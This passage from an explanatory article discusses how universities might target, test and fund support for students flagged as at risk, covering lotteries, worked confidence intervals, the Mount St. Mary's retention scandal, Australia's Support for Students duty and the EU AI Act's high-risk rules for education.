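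The ACSES brief advises managers to consider moving resources away from untargeted campaigns, which goes beyond what the trial found. The trial compared the scheme with ordinary support, so it cannot show that targeted messages work better than messages to everyone. The outreach made no difference to the least active students, as Times Higher Education's *Beyond saving* (2025) also reports. The practitioners' guide therefore recommends emailing and texting students with 10 to 15 clicks and testing other approaches for those with fewer than 10.

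If the aim is more passes, a A$10 message breaks even when it raises the pass rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Detecting that effect from a starting rate of 60 per cent would take about 600,000 students in each group. No university can run such a trial, so a university that required proof that every cheap message pays for itself would send none. A similarly small harm would also go undetected. Cheap information is easiest to justify when it is useful whatever the student's risk, such as the date of the fee deadline or how to get an extension. The university can send such information to everyone, so it may not need a risk list.

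### Rationing a service that works on average

Suppose a good trial has found that tutoring raises the pass rate by 5 percentage points on average among 1,200 flagged students, and the university has 400 tutoring places. It should fill them all if the gain is worth the cost. Choosing 400 of the flagged students at random would produce about 20 extra passes.

Putting the riskiest students first would also require evidence that the benefit rises with risk, or a moral reason to give them priority. Without either, drawing lots is a fair default. Offering places to whoever replies first would favour students who read their email and have free time, and would make the later results much harder to interpret.

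Evidence of an average benefit also has to come from a similar service. In a trial at eleven universities, intensive advising raised graduation rates at Georgia State but had no detectable effect on them at the other ten. Another university that copies the programme should therefore keep checking its results.

### Drawing lots when the effect is unknown

A lottery is even more useful when nobody knows whether the help works. Suppose 1,200 students have similar risk scores, staff have time to call 400, and the university picks those 400 at random. All 1,200 can still use its ordinary services, and any student who seems to be in danger gets help regardless of the draw.

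After a year, 300 of the 400 students in the call group are still enrolled (75 per cent), compared with 560 of the other 800 (70 per cent). The call group includes students who never answered. The difference is 5 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 400 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 800) = 0.027,

or 2.7 points. The 95 per cent interval is therefore about −0.3 to 10.3 points. If similar groups have the same results in the next two years, the interval narrows.

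| Results so far | Estimated gain | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5 points | −0.3 to 10.3 | Keep making 400 calls and drawing lots, but hire no permanent staff |
| Two years | 5 points | 1.3 to 8.7 | Continue as planned and prepare a budget for more calls |
| Three years | 5 points | 1.9 to 8.1 | Call everyone if a gain of 1.9 points would cover the cost |

After the first year, the best estimate is that the calls kept 20 students enrolled, but the result is not statistically significant and the data are compatible with no effect. It would be a mistake either to cancel the calls for lack of significance or to announce a success. Even if the true gain is 5 points, one year of data has slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of producing a significant result, while three years of data combined have about an 89 per cent chance.

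The university should choose the three-year period in advance. If it tested the results every year and stopped at the first significant difference in either direction, it would have about an 11 per cent chance of finding an effect when the calls did nothing, instead of the intended 5 per cent. It should also count each student only once and compare the groups within each year, in case the calls or the students change from year to year.

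The decision after three years depends on the cost. If keeping one more student is worth A$4,000 and a call costs A$40, the calls need to raise continuation by 1 percentage point to cover their cost. The whole interval is above that, so the university should find the money to call the other 800 students and stop drawing lots. This would cost A$32,000 a year and keep about 40 more students enrolled, or about 15 if the true gain is at the bottom of the interval. If the support costs A$200 per student, it has to raise continuation by 5 points. The interval includes values above and below that, so the university should keep the lottery and not expand the support.

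It should also decide beforehand when to give up. If both groups had a continuation rate of 70 per cent for three years, the interval would be about −3.2 to 3.2 points. That would rule out the gain needed to justify the A$200 service, so the service should end. It would not rule out the 1-point gain needed to justify an A$40 call, but staff could reasonably use the 400 places to test something else.

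Signs of harm justify stopping sooner. If 65 per cent of the call group continued in the first year, compared with 70 per cent of the others, the interval for the difference would be about −10.7 to 0.7 percentage points. This would not be conclusive, but the best estimate would be that the calls had caused 20 students to leave, so the university should pause the calls and find out why.

### Acting before proof

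A reasonable guess that an action helps is enough to start when the action is inexpensive, easy to reverse and unlikely to do harm. Doing nothing is also an unproven policy, and students who are struggling now cannot wait three years for a result. If calls raise continuation by 5 points, a university that waits for proof before making any loses 20 students a year who could have stayed.

The main argument against acting early is that well-meant support can do harm, as compulsory advising may have done at Montgomery County Community College. Support also takes staff time that could go to something better. And once a university calls every flagged student, it no longer has a comparison group to show whether the calls help. An ineffective scheme can then run for years because staff judge it by the students who thanked them.

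When the university can make only 400 calls, choosing who gets them by lottery avoids most of this conflict, because it makes all 400 from the first day and still learns whether they work. The choice is harder when it could call everyone, because a test then means withholding calls it could have made. A simple reminder should probably go to everyone, but the case for testing first is much stronger for a compulsory meeting.

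### Funding costly new support

Acting early is harder to justify when the intervention costs more. Suppose an adviser costs $90,000 a year and has 150 students, the starting caseload for most advisers in the MAAPS trial. That is $600 per student per year, or $1,800 over three years. The trial ruled out an average gain in the graduation rate of more than about 2 percentage points, so each extra graduate would cost at least $90,000. With Georgia State's gain of 7 points, each extra graduate would cost about $26,000, and each further year of advising would add about $8,600 to that figure.

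The salary is an assumption, but the comparison shows why the size of the effect matters more here than the accuracy of the risk list. A more accurate list could direct advisers to different students, but it could not make a programme worthwhile if the programme helps hardly any of them.

Small projects can suggest what to test. Wonkhe describes one at Leeds Trinity University in England that offered six one-to-one coaching sessions to ethnic minority students whom staff considered at risk of disengaging. The evaluation found that students submitted work earlier and attended more lectures. Funding limited the coaching to 30 students, too few to measure an effect on continuation, and much of the work depended on one associate professor. A sensible next step would be to offer more places by lottery, with temporary funding, before creating permanent posts.

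### Steering students out

In 2015 Mount St. Mary's University, a small Catholic university in Maryland, planned to use a survey to help find first-year students who should leave. The student newspaper, The Mountain Echo, revealed the plan in January 2016. Its article *Mount President’s Attempt to Improve Retention Rate* reports that the university gave new students the survey during orientation on 22 August. The introduction described the survey to students as a tool for learning about themselves, with no wrong answers. The New Republic's *This university compares at-risk students to cuddly bunnies* reports that the survey asked about their mental health and family finances, and for their identification numbers.

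The evening before, the president, Simon Newman, had emailed the provost that he wanted 20 to 25 people to leave by 25 September, when the university would count its students for the federal government. Its retention rate would depend on that count. "This one thing will boost our retention 4-5%", he wrote. Greg Murry, who ran the first-year seminar programme, said he warned Newman that the university might remove students who would have succeeded. According to Murry, Newman replied that there would be "some collateral damage".

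The plan failed because staff supplied no names, even after the president's office extended the deadline to 2 October. Newman told the university community that it had never been a goal to "kick out" students for doing badly. He explained that the plan was meant to serve students better, possibly by helping them succeed at a less selective institution, Higher Ed Dive reports. He did acknowledge telling a colleague to "drown the bunnies", according to Las Vegas Sun's *2 college faculty fired in scandal*, and later resigned.

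An invented class of 500 shows how such a plan can raise a retention rate without helping anyone.

| Who leaves before the count | Students counted | Still enrolled a year later | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 25 who would have left anyway | 475 | 400 | 84% |
| 25, of whom 10 would have stayed | 475 | 390 | 82% |

In the last row, the rate improves even though the university has lost ten students who would have stayed. This is an extreme example of what can go wrong when an educational goal is reduced to a single number. Ten of the 15 education researchers interviewed for *Lost in Translation* criticised papers for making that reduction.

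A student who leaves because of a wrong flag may never get the chance to prove it wrong. For *Mount St. Mary’s president resigns in the wake of “bunnies” comment*, Scott interviewed Grace Wagler, a third-year student at the university who had found her first year traumatic. Wagler said she would have left that year if someone had told her to, but she stayed with the help of a faculty adviser. Had she left, the university's records would have counted her as a student who did not finish, and training a model on those records would have raised the predicted risk for students like her.

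A university can justify steering students out only with evidence that they do better elsewhere than they would have done by staying, and no accuracy test can provide that evidence. Curtin's messages about the fee deadline are easier to defend because students made their own decision and kept the money. Even there, the university should tell students how uncertain the prediction is.

Restrictions based on actual results can also do harm. Under an earlier Australian rule, students who failed more than half of their first-year units lost access to Commonwealth assistance. The government removed the rule after a national review found that it disproportionately affected First Nations students, students from poorer backgrounds and other disadvantaged groups, according to the Australian Department of Education's *Support for Students Policy frequently asked questions*.

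### Australia's duty to identify and support students

The government replaced that rule with a duty on universities and other approved providers to have and follow a support policy. The duty began on 1 January 2024 and the full requirements took effect on 1 April, according to the Australian Government Department of Education. The legal text is the Australian Government's *Higher Education Provider Amendment (Support for Students Policy) Guidelines 2023* (2023). Each policy must explain how the provider identifies students at risk of failing a unit and how it proactively offers them support. The listed risk factors include an earlier failed unit, low participation and no previous use of support services.

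These requirements give universities more reason to flag students. Curtin University's *Support For Students Policy* (2023), for example, commits the university to monitoring students' progress and engagement and contacting those it identifies as at risk. But the guidelines do not require a predictive model or set a threshold. Their example of low participation is a student who has attended no classes or has not engaged with any online content, which is much less activity than Curtin's 15 clicks.

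The guidelines also do not show which support works. Providers must report every year on the efficacy of their services, but the information is qualitative and the guidelines do not call for a comparison group. They do call for examples of how services helped students, which a university could supply even if the services had no effect on average. The Australian Government Department of Education's *Support for Students Policy* says that 146 providers submitted the first reports and that the department accepted all of them as compliant. This is evidence that providers met the reporting rules, but it does not show whether their support raised pass rates.

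The Australian Government Department of Education reserves enforcement for serious cases. A provider that ignores a compliance notice can face a civil penalty of up to 60 penalty units or lose its approval, according to the department's *Compliance requirements*.

A lottery for extra calls is probably compatible with the duty if every identified student still gets a proactive offer of suitable support. Its results would also give the university much stronger evidence for its annual report than a few success stories would.

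### How the EU AI Act treats risk lists

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by their intended purpose and classes some educational uses as high-risk. These uses are allowed but require safeguards such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says that learning analytics platforms that track engagement and give teachers insights should not count as high-risk. A system that only prompts a tutor to call a student would therefore probably not be high-risk.

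Under the draft guidelines, the same score could become high-risk if the university used it, for example, to assign students to particular courses or programmes, determine whether they progress to the next level, or assess their eligibility for scholarships. Leaving the final decision to a person does not change the classification. If a system has one of these uses and profiles individual students, it also cannot qualify for the exemptions for minor or preparatory tasks.

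The boundary of the high-risk category is not always clear. The draft places continuous feedback and learning support outside it, but its discussion of systems that assess a student's appropriate level of education includes recommending extra reading support for a student with dyslexia. Under the draft, a tool that suggests optional tutoring seems to fall outside the category, while one that places students in a compulsory remedial course probably falls within it. The Act also bans systems that infer students' emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons.

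The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for education were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The regulation attributes the compliance problems behind the change partly to delays in technical standards and national oversight.

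The amendment also lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help a university check whether its model makes different errors for different groups, even if the model is not high-risk.

The classification guidelines could still change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.
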